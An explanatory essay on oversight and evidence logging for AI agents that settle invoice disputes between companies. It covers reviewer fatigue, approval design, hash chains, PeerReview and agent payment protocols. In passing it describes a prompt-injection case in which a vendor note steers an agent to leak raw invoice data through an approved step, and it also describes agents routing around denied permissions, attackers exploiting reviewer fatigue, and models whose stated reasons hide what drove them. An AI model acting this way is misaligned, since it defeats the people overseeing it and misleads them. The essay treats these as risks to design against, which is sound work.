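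It is hard to notice when an agent exceeds its authority, because each step may be allowed. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both approved, and nothing in the request shows that the file contains data the user wanted to withhold.

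Refusing one step may not stop the agent either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, explains that agents are designed to look for another route when a user denies them permission. It recommends letting users rule out a whole approach as well as a single action. Separating agents' duties, as with goods receipts, also helps. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns about a single agent that can create vendors, approve invoices and release payments.

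Errors can repeatedly favor one company without any wrongdoing. If each error were equally likely to favor either company, all ten in a run of ten would favor the same one about once in 512 runs. A buyer with 1,000 suppliers should expect about two such runs by chance. People are also more likely to complain about missing goods than extra ones, so the test should cover every discrepancy the software found, not just those somebody raised.

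### Compulsory escalation in derivatives trading

Banks and their customers have had to follow rules of this kind for years when they trade derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. A common type is the swap, in which two parties exchange payments. Each party keeps its own record of the terms and estimates the contract's value itself. When no clearing house stands between them, regulators require them to compare those records.

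eCFR's *Portfolio reconciliation* gives the American rule, 17 CFR 23.502, as it stood in August 2026. The European requirements under EMIR, the EU's main law on derivatives, are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 149/2013* (2013). That regulation is still in force with later amendments, and the table gives its terms as adopted.

| | United States | European Union |
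|---|---|---|
| Comparing records, major parties | Every business day for 500 or more contracts, weekly for 51 to 499, quarterly for 50 or fewer | Same |
| Comparing records, smaller parties | Quarterly for more than 100 contracts, otherwise yearly | Same |
| Difference the parties may ignore | Valuations less than 10% apart | None stated |
| Deadline | Between dealers, material terms immediately and valuations within five business days | A specific process for disputes still open after five business days |
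| Report to the regulator | Valuation disputes above $20 million, after three business days between dealers or five with others | Disputes above €15 million that have been open for at least 15 business days |

The European rule requires the parties to agree on their arrangements before they enter into the contract. The Commission suggests that their dispute procedure could use outside arbitration or a market poll, which means asking other firms for a price. In both systems, reporting a large open dispute to the regulator alerts someone with authority over both parties, but it doesn't decide who is right.

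The American 10% tolerance for swap valuations would be a bad model for invoices. A buyer and supplier who copied it could ignore the $908, which is 7.6% of $12,000. Valuations are estimates, so honest firms can differ on them, but dealers have no such allowance for the material terms of a swap. The number of cartons and the agreed price are more like terms than estimates, so any tolerance for them should be small.

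A parallel rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission addresses the problem of many small differences. FINRA's *SEA Rule 15Fi-3 and Related Interpretations* shows that a dealer must report an unresolved dispute above $20 million "at either the transaction or portfolio level". Five hundred disputed valuations of $50,000 each would total $25 million, although each is far below the limit.

Two trading companies could adopt the same kind of deadline, sending any discrepancy still open after a set time to a person, however confident the agents are. For goods, the deadline has to fall before the evidence disappears. Five business days would be too long in the $908 case because the supplier's right to a recount ends sooner.

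### When reviewers receive too many disputes

Derivatives dealers are few and closely regulated, but the American system for certain medical bills shows what can happen when thousands of parties can escalate disputes. Under the No Surprises Act, if an insurer and an out-of-network doctor or hospital can't agree on a payment, either can take the dispute to a certified arbitrator, who chooses between their offers.

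The government opened the system in April 2022. In the first year, arbitrators reached a payment decision in only 8% of the disputes submitted, according to an official fact sheet hosted by the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2025). More than 600,000 disputes were waiting at the start of 2025. *The No Surprises Act IDR Process*, from Georgetown's health insurance center (CHIR), reports that the volume "continues to exceed all expectations". Parties filed almost 590,000 disputes in the first half of 2024 and about 1.2 million in the first half of 2025. In the second half of 2025 they filed 1,372,563, or about 7,500 a day, according to the *Supplemental Background on Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Public Use Files* from CMS, which helps run the system.

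A few companies file most of the disputes. In late 2025 the top ten accounted for about 66% and the top three, which represent thousands of clinicians, for 38%. Filing on that scale must depend heavily on software, but CMS doesn't report how many filings were automated, or whether hospitals used AI to prepare claims or insurers used it to answer them. The surge therefore isn't proof of what AI agents do, though agents could let much smaller companies file at such volumes.

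Much of the arbitrators' work is checking whether a dispute is eligible, before they consider payment. The other side challenged 42% of the disputes filed in late 2025 as ineligible, and the arbitrators had to check every one. They found 19% ineligible, down from 69% in the first half of 2022. HFMA, an association of healthcare finance managers, calls these checks the biggest bottleneck.

Doctors, hospitals and air ambulance companies won about 85% of the payment decisions in late 2025. In about 87% of cases, the winning offer was above the insurer's benchmark, which is roughly its median in-network rate. Rosso and Shen (2025), in *No Surprises Act Independent Dispute Resolution Process and Data Analysis for 2024*, found that the median winning offer in surgery disputes rose from around 3 times the benchmark in early 2023 to around 13 times in late 2024.

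Insurers argue that providers exploit the process to win much higher payments, Healthcare Dive reports, and some insurers are suing the companies that file most often. Providers cite their 85% win rate as support for their claims. The American College of Radiology notes that insurers calculate the benchmark themselves. According to CMS, insurers often base their offers on that benchmark, while providers often use past payments and network rates. The win rate could mean that insurers pay too little at first, that arbitrators are too generous, or that providers file only their best cases, and the figures don't show which explanation is right.

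In 17% of the payment decisions, or about 195,000, the outcome depended on neither benchmark. One side had failed to make an offer or pay its fees, so the arbitrator had to rule for the other. Providers won 90% of these cases. A company whose agents send more disputes than the other side can answer could also win some by default, whatever the evidence.

The system has largely recovered. In late 2025 arbitrators closed more disputes than parties filed, and they made 62% of payment decisions within 30 business days, up from 37% in the first half of the year. CMS credits two more arbitration organizations, better guidance and automatic checks on new filings, including one for duplicates. These figures don't measure whether the awards were right.

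A company deciding whether to file compares its own fee with what it might win and has no reason to count the delay it causes for others. The escalation formula also leaves out this delay if c covers only the time spent on one case. When reviewers are busy, c should also include the value of the cases they won't reach. For example, if 30 disputes pass the $400 threshold in a day and the staff can properly review only ten, they should take the ten where review is worth most. Software could return incomplete files to the agents before a person opens them.

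### How well people review agents' work

Even with enough time, reviewers may catch less than the assumed r = 0.7. The lowest rate comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a report on its coding agent. In the study, 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent, which asked permission before running commands. In each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

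People often call this decline approval fatigue. Ordinary users of the product approve 97% of permission requests, though most are probably safe. They reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so people seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Anthropic was arguing for its automatic checker, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The testers also weren't protecting their own code. An accountant who knows that two companies disagree would probably be more alert.

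Another problem is that people may trust an agent too much. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the visible checks. The participants fixed 28 of 71 such faults. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others. Better programmers did better, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

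When an invoice matches, as when code passes its checks, nothing prompts the reviewer to look further. A recent failure may help reviewers catch hidden faults for a while. In a small sample, participants fixed half of the hidden faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

Similar evidence comes from real work. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people as they reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. From the earliest tenth of their reviews to the latest, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they did not measure code quality directly, so the agents' code may have improved.

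*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that experienced users let agents act without approval more often, but also interrupt them more often. Fewer approvals don't necessarily mean less oversight if people are saving their attention for the cases that need it.

The next table applies the formula to measured rates, still with p = 0.2 and c = $40. Hossain and colleagues' figures come from a study in which 80 people approved or refused an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

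| Reviewers | r | f | Loss above which review pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example used so far | 70% | 5% | $400 |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary approval request | 45% | 8% | $1,714 |
| Hossain and colleagues, redesigned request | 76% | 14% | $1,043 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 39% | 5% (assumed) | $1,029 |
| Anthropic's testers | 14% | 5% (assumed) | None; review does harm |

With any of the measured rates, the $908 case would stay with the agents. However, the formula treats a mistaken refusal as a full loss, which it needn't be. If a refusal only sent the case for a second $40 review that restored the right answer, the redesigned request would pay for itself above about $294 and the ordinary one above about $474, so the $908 case would go to a person. A reviewer who doubts the agents' answer should therefore be able to send it back for more evidence without having to replace it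 with another figure immediately.

None of these studies tested staff on a dispute between two companies. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) warns that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks and that research on real workplaces is only beginning, so a company should measure its own reviewers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors among the cases they see, which would give an estimate of r. Adding cases with known right answers would do the same for f. The paper also recommends moving people between tasks and not using reviewers who benefit when the agent's work is approved.

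If reviewers become less accurate as their workload grows, sending them more cases can let more errors through. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who is perfect for the first 25 cases and then tires. When software sent that reviewer all 125 agent actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions. Turan assumed the rate of tiring rather than measuring it in people, so the result supports limiting referrals but doesn't establish what the limit should be.

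Attackers can also exploit a reviewer's fatigue. In the same simulation, an attacker who hid one harmful action among 50 routine ones succeeded 40% of the time when the software referred most routine actions to the reviewer, and never when it referred about a quarter of them. A supplier could similarly hide a bad credit note request among dozens of trivial queries. The buyer could limit how many low-value cases one trading partner can send to its staff each day.

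### What the reviewer needs to see

A longer record of what the agents did isn't enough for a person to catch their errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who read in an agent's log that it had put three items in an online shopping cart and believed it, though the cart held only two. In a later study with 12 people, a clearer display helped them find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than people using the old display.

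Giving the reviewer too little information is also a problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request didn't make clear what the action would do.

Hossain and colleagues offer the most useful design for an approval request. The request quotes the user's original instruction, names the exact action, describes its combined effect in one statement, links that statement to the evidence and shows where evidence is missing. People approved 24.2% of the forbidden actions with this request, compared with 55.0% with an ordinary one. The typical decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, a trivial delay compared with $40.

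Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. A plain chronological log with the same facts brought unsafe approvals down to 32.5%, and the further gain from the new layout could be due to chance. The layout didn't help with faults that depended on several linked steps, where people approved 7 of 30 forbidden actions with either version. The software that prepares the statements also missed about one violation in nine, and a reviewer would get no warning of those.

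For the $908 case, a request on these lines might read:

*The contract makes the buyer's count decide the quantity and the last confirmed order decide the price. The agent proposes to pay $11,092 and ask for a credit note for $908. This would treat three cartons as undelivered and the emailed price as never agreed. Nobody has recounted the cartons. The person who signed the carrier's receipt for 50 did not count them. The agent has not searched the purchasing manager's mailbox for a reply to the email. The right to a recount ends on Tuesday.*

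The reviewer should be able to open the contract clause, the original email, both sides' carton codes and the carrier's receipt, since either agent's summary could repeat that agent's mistake. The reviewer might note a provisional answer before seeing the agents' recommendation, so that the recommendation doesn't become the starting point.

The last four sentences of the request matter most because they identify what a person can still find out. A reviewer who can phone the purchasing manager and send somebody to the warehouse before Tuesday has a good chance of learning something the agents didn't know, while one who can only reread the agents' documents may do no better than the agents.

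## What must be logged for an outsider to judge the dispute?

The two companies need to log what each of them recorded and when, what each agent received, claimed and checked, what authority it had, and who approved the result. An arbitrator or auditor who reviews the $908 dispute months later has only what the companies kept, while a manager who reviews it within a few days can still phone a colleague or send somebody to count cartons.

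Ordinary logs typically record a payment without linking it to anyone's intent or approval, according to *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026). *Agent Action Capsules* (Mih, 2026) separates whether an action was permitted from what the agent did. An outsider needs records of both, because the buyer's agent might have permission to pay $11,092 but pay $12,000, or it might pay $11,092 before anyone had approved it.

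The outsider has no reason to trust either company's database, because each company can edit its own. A tamper-evident log reduces that problem by making later changes detectable.

### Fixing what a record contained

Hashes can show whether evidence has changed, as well as identify a contract version. If the buyer's agent stores a hash of the supplier's price email and someone later adds a sentence applying the new price to open orders, the altered email's hash won't match the stored one.

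A digital signature links the content to a key. If the warehouse signs the goods receipt for 940 units, the buyer will struggle to deny having issued it. But if the agent, the warehouse and the purchasing manager share one company key, an outsider can't tell which of them signed, so each needs a separate key.

Each entry in a hash chain includes the hash of the previous entry, which fixes their order. Suppose the goods receipt is entry 41 in the buyer's log and Friday's shortage report is entry 42. If the buyer later changed 940 to 920 in entry 41, that entry's hash would no longer match the one stored in entry 42. But the buyer could recalculate every later hash and sign the new chain with its own keys. An outsider could then detect the change only if someone else held a hash from the original chain. Kotecha's protocol allows either the participant or the dispute service to sign each event.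 A service that signed everything could rewrite the whole case undetected unless the companies had kept earlier hashes.

A trusted timestamp comes from an outside authority, which receives a hash, adds the time and signs both. Kotecha requires a timestamp for every piece of evidence. In the $908 case, a trusted timestamp from Friday afternoon would show that the shortage report existed before Monday's deadline, but not that the buyer had sent it.

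### Proving receipt and exposing a second history

To prove that a message arrived, the sender needs an acknowledgement signed by the recipient. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system that builds in these acknowledgements for computers whose owners may not trust each other.

Under this method, the supplier's agent would log the price amendment before sending it, and attach a signed statement of the log entry's number and hash. The buyer's agent would check the signature, log the message and return an acknowledgement with the signed number and hash of its own log entry. The supplier could then prove the buyer had received the amendment, and the buyer could prove exactly what the supplier had sent. The acknowledgement would not mean the buyer had agreed to the price.

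A signed number and hash of this kind, called a log head here, can also expose a company that keeps two histories. Suppose the buyer has borrowed against its stock, and shows the supplier a log in which entry 41 records 940 units but shows its bank one in which entry 41 records 1,000. Each log looks consistent on its own. If the supplier and the bank compare log heads for the same entry, they will find the buyer's signature on two different hashes. If their log heads are for different entries, they can ask the buyer for everything in between, and the buyer can supply entries that match both heads only if it kept a single log.

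A supplier and a buyer's bank normally have no reason to talk to each other, so somebody has to collect the log heads and compare them.

### How PeerReview works

PeerReview assigns that job to witnesses, which are other computers that check a particular participant. The procedure has five steps.

1. Each participant logs every message it sends or receives and the other inputs and outputs of the program under review. It also saves occasional snapshots of the program's state.
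2. Anyone who receives a log head from a participant passes it to that participant's witnesses.
3. A witness takes the lowest-numbered and highest-numbered log heads and demands all the entries between them. These must form one chain that matches every other log head the witness holds.
4. The witness starts a trusted copy of the participant's program from a snapshot, feeds in the logged inputs and compares the outputs with the log. This is called replay, and any difference proves a fault.
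5. The witness makes the signed log head and the relevant entries available. Others can repeat the check, so they don't have to take the witness's word for it.

A participant that stays silent is harder to judge, because the network may be at fault. The witnesses mark the participant as suspected until it answers. If the buyer's agent never acknowledged the price amendment, the supplier could ask the buyer's witnesses to deliver it, and the buyer would remain suspected until it acknowledged the amendment.

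The system never proves a fault against an honest participant, and any fault that affects an honest participant eventually leads to proof or lasting suspicion. The second guarantee requires that either the participant or at least one of its witnesses is honest. A buyer's own subsidiary would therefore be a poor sole witness for the buyer, and the supplier's auditor or an arbitration body would be better.

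If the system has to catch every fault, the number of messages grows with the square of the number of participants, which limits the system to a few hundred participants. Two companies and their witnesses are far fewer than that. A log head took up 156 bytes in the original version. If a company handled 50,000 invoices a year with 20 messages each, storing two log heads per message would take about 312 megabytes a year. The company would need newer cryptography, because the 156-byte log head used a hash function and a key length that are now too weak.

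Haeberlen and colleagues acknowledge that PeerReview can't easily detect false information from outside the system. Their example is a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. A clerk who counts 47 cartons and enters 50 creates the same problem. PeerReview also tests whether a participant followed the program's rules, whatever their purpose. A buyer's agent that waited until staff had unpacked the cartons would commit no fault unless a rule required it to act sooner.

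### What to keep when a model can't repeat its answer

Replay relies on the same program always giving the same output for the same inputs. Language models usually don't, partly because they choose among likely words at random. Turning off the random choice may not be enough. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) describes a test that sent one open-weight model the same prompt 1,000 times with random choice turned off. The model gave 80 different answers, because the server grouped requests differently from moment to moment and this changed how it rounded numbers. Rewriting the relevant software made all 1,000 answers identical.

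A company that runs its own model could therefore make replay work, though the model would run more slowly. A company that rents a model usually can't control the server, and the provider may have withdrawn that version by the time an arbitrator sees the case. If a witness treated every difference between the replayed answer and the logged one as proof of a fault, it would accuse honest companies.

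The company should keep what the model received and produced, including its instructions, the documents in the form it received them, each tool request and result, and its output. The log should also identify the model's version and settings, and the version of the ordinary software around it.

An auditor can then replay everything except the model. PeerReview already separates the program it checks from parts it doesn't, such as the user interface. A company could put the model among the unchecked parts and log its answers as inputs to the checked program. If the model extracted a quantity of 940 and a price of $11.80, the matching software should calculate $11,092 every time. If the software paid $12,000 instead, replay would reveal the fault.

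Running the model again can still help if the same version is available, although it can't show what the model did the first time. If the model misreads the price email in all 20 new attempts, the company should check other invoices for the same mistake. If it misreads the email only once in 20, the original error was more likely a one-off.

### What current standards record

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in 2025, can preserve a record of what a buyer and seller agreed to. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, work on the standard will continue at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body.

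AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has the seller sign the order's contents first. The buyer's side then signs a Checkout Mandate containing a hash of the signed order, and the seller returns a signed receipt with a hash of the mandate. A Payment Mandate and its receipt cover the payment and refer to the same order. In a dispute, a verifier recalculates the hashes to confirm that the documents belong together.

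AP2 can also help show an agent's authority. A person can sign an "open" mandate that limits the sellers, items, quantities and budget. The agent later signs a "closed" mandate for a specific order, which an outsider can compare with the open one.

With AP2, both companies in the $908 case could have held the same order at $11.80, signed by both. An unanswered email would then have been weak evidence for $12.00. The protocol wouldn't help with the cartons, because the checkout receipt records whether the checkout succeeded and the order number, but not what arrived. AP2 also leaves it to others to keep and retrieve the evidence.

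The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol can preserve what the agents told each other. Its basic record is the task, which contains an identifier, a context identifier, a status, results, the message history and metadata, according to Google Cloud's *Task*. Agents can fetch a task later, but Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* provides no way to fetch or list individual messages. A message sent outside any task could be lost unless one of the agents saved it.

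None of the six task fields is a signature, so each company should hash and sign its own copy when the task ends. Each company also needs to log its agent's checks separately, because the A2A specification lets agents cooperate without sharing their plans or tools. The task record might show that the buyer's agent rejected $12.00 but not which mailboxes it had searched.

The companies could use SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) to prove that a record existed at a certain point. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), which has the consensus of the IETF, defines SCITT mainly for software supply chains but allows other uses.

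Under SCITT, whoever makes a statement signs it and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks that the statement meets its registration policy, adds it to an append-only log and returns a signed receipt, which others can verify without contacting the service. The buyer's warehouse could register its count on Wednesday, before the buyer's agent opened the invoice. The buyer couldn't then claim that its first count was different. The warehouse can encrypt the count if it doesn't want the service to read it.

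Several drafts apply this to agents. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) has the company that runs the agent sign its records and an independent custodian keep them. Kuehlewind and Birkholz add attestation, evidence about the software and settings that produced a record, which helps show whether the record is authentic. A SCITT receipt shows that the record existed when claimed. Both drafts expired in the fall of 2026, so neither is a settled standard.

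### A log entry for the missing cartons

These standards provide signatures and receipts, but the companies still have to decide what an entry about an invoice should contain. The table gives a minimal entry for the quantity line in the $908 case, assuming the supplier demanded a recount that found 47 cartons.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original values | Buyer 940 units, supplier 1,000 units |
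| Source documents | Buyer's goods receipt from Wednesday and supplier's invoice, with a hash of each |
| Counterparty's claim | Supplier claims to have shipped 50 cartons and cites the carrier's receipt, with a hash of its message |
| Check performed | Two warehouse staff who hadn't seen either figure recounted on Tuesday and found 47 sealed cartons labeled 20 units each. They didn't open the cartons. Nobody has checked the supplier's packing scans. |
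| Rule applied | Quantity row of the precedence table, version 3, under which the buyer's goods receipt governs |
| Resolution type | Decided by rule, with 940 units payable |
| Approver | Accounts payable supervisor, with a link to the document giving authority for adjustments up to $1,000 |
| Superseded entry | Hash of Friday's entry, which treated 940 as provisional |

The log software would add an entry number, the time, the previous entry's hash, the agent and model version, and a signature. The supplier's agent would acknowledge the entry without having to agree with it.

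The price needs its own entry. If one entry covered the whole $908, an outsider might not be able to tell that the companies had resolved the count but not the price.

The logs need hashes of the source documents because, as Eberhardt and Habiba point out, separate logs can record a check and an acceptance without proving that both concerned the same version of an offer. Recording the approver helps prevent the problem found in the A²-Failures study, in which nobody could trace a record to its authorization.

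An outsider can judge from the resolution type how much the final figure proves. Besides "decided by rule", the companies could use "corrected on evidence", "settled with the facts disputed", "ruled by an adjudicator" and "unresolved". If an arbitrator later decided that 1,000 units had arrived, the ruling would go in a new entry that supersedes this one, as under Stone's procedure.

### What a valid log leaves unproved

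The entry, like the receipt with three signatures, would pass every cryptographic check even if the two warehouse staff had never counted the cartons. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in SCITT, which holds dishonest signers accountable but doesn't stop them. Carton codes, photographs and a witness from the carrier would provide better evidence of the count than more signatures.

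An agent's explanation of its decision is also weak evidence. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models hints about the answers to test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. Newer models have replaced both, but an agent's stated reason may still not be what drove its decision.

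The buyer's agent might write that it rejected $12.00 because nobody had accepted the email, when the real cause was an instruction to keep payments low. The log should keep that explanation but label it as the agent's claim. An auditor could then rerun the case several times with and without the instruction. If the agent rejected $12.00 only when the instruction was present, its stated reason would look doubtful.

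A log can also be incomplete from the start. Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT Transparency Logs*, proposes a log of requests that AI systems refuse, and cautions that such a log can't prove nothing happened outside it. In the $908 case, the buyer's agent might find a clerk's reply of "fine" to the price email and never log the search.

The best protection is to have other systems keep records too. Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose that each tool or service record the request it received instead of relying on the agent's account of it. The buyer's mail server would then have a record of the search even if the agent didn't log it.

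A company can still refuse to hand over its records. The contract could let an arbitrator assume a missing entry supports the other side, provided the other side holds an acknowledgement proving the entry existed. An exception for genuine system failures would be fair, as long as the company reported the failure at the time.

### Showing only part of a log

A full log would help the outsider most, but the buyer's log also contains other suppliers' prices, and the supplier's may reveal its costs. With selective disclosure, a company signs a list of hashes, one for each field, and later reveals only the fields a particular reader needs. The reader hashes those fields and checks the results against the signed list.

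Each field needs a random string, as when the agents commit to their figures in advance, so that nobody can find a hidden price by guessing. AP2's mandates use selective disclosure. For example, a company can hide the seller's signed order but must leave its hash visible, so a payment processor can link the payment to the order without learning what the buyer bought.

A company may reveal only what helps its case. An AP2 rule deals with this well. If a mandate limits which sellers an agent may use, the check fails unless the list shown to the verifier includes the seller in question. Two companies could similarly agree to reject a claim if the claimant withholds the source document, the check performed or the approver.

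Even hidden entries can leak information. If the supplier receives entries 41 and 97 from the buyer's dispute log in the same week, it can infer that the buyer made 55 other entries in between. A separate log for each trading partner would prevent this, but it would make it easier for the buyer to give partners conflicting accounts, so an auditor should receive the heads of all the logs.

For anything more sensitive, the companies can give the full log to an auditor or arbitrator who has agreed to keep it confidential. American trade secret law protects information only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company should get that agreement before it sends the log. In a lawsuit, a federal court can order the parties to protect trade secrets.

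### Keeping the log

Haeberlen and colleagues recommend keeping log entries for at least several months, which is long enough to catch a faulty computer but too short for most commercial disputes. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which most American states have adopted for sales of goods, a company normally has four years to sue, though the contract can shorten this to as little as one year. In England, the usual limit for a contract claim is six years.

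Tax rules set separate minimums. American businesses generally keep tax records for at least three years, British businesses keep VAT records for six, and German businesses now keep invoices for eight. These rules clearly cover invoices and credit notes but may not cover an agent's instructions or search results, so the contract should set a period for those. One sensible choice is to keep the full record of a disputed invoice until the deadline for suing has passed, and to delete most working records for undisputed invoices sooner.

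The companies also have to preserve whatever an outsider would need to check old signatures. Eberhardt and Habiba explain that checking a signature requires trusted evidence of which key was valid when it was made. Stone would store this evidence with the dispute, so that verification doesn't depend on a website that may have closed.

A company may have to suspend its normal deletion schedule because of a dispute. In American federal courts, a company that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records. If it loses records that nobody can replace, the judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. If it meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, the judge can presume that the records were unfavorable. When the buyer's agent reports the shortage, its software should therefore stop deleting anything connected with that delivery.

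### Using the log as evidence

Arbitrators usually have more freedom than judges to decide what evidence to accept, and a $908 dispute is unlikely to reach court. The court rules still matter for larger disputes and are a good guide to what makes a log credible.

In the American states that have adopted UETA, section 13 prevents courts from excluding a record solely because it is electronic. The party offering the record still has to show that it is what they claim it is. Since 2017, Rule 902 of the Federal Rules of Evidence has let a qualified person do this with a written certificate, which can rely on a hash to show that a copy matches the original. The other side can still argue that the contents are wrong.

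The rule against hearsay restricts the use of out-of-court statements to prove that what they assert is true. Business records are an exception if they were made as a regular practice, at about the time of the event, by someone who knew what happened or relied on someone who did. The warehouse's count would probably qualify. The carrier's receipt would be easier to attack as proof of 50 cartons, because the person who signed it hadn't counted them. A report that an agent wrote specially after the dispute began might also be open to attack, because the buyer could have prepared it for the lawsuit.

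American courts usually treat purely automatic output as outside the hearsay rule because no person made the statement. A tracking device's record of when a truck arrived is a simple example, but an agent's conclusion that an email didn't change the price is more like an expert's opinion. In August 2025 a federal rules committee published a draft Rule 707, not yet in force, that would apply the reliability test for expert testimony to some machine output offered without an expert.

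The agents should label settlement offers and log them apart from statements of fact. Rule 408 generally prevents a party from using the other side's offers to prove whether a disputed claim is valid or how much it is worth. If the buyer's agent offers to accept a $454 credit, the supplier shouldn't be able to use that offer as proof that the buyer doubted its own count.

Under the EU's eIDAS regulation, courts presume that a timestamp from a qualified provider shows the correct time and that nobody has changed the data since. A 2024 amendment created a similar presumption for the order and integrity of records in a qualified electronic ledger, but neither presumption covers whether the recorded count is correct.

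English courts have long presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't. The Post Office's Horizon cases showed how dangerous this presumption can be when one side controls the records. Courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in branches, many of them based on shortfalls that the Horizon software reported. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause such shortfalls. The Post Office had at first resisted handing over the supplier's log of known errors. The government opened a review of the presumption in 2025. Two companies that rely on agents could agree to disclose known faults in any software that produced a disputed figure.
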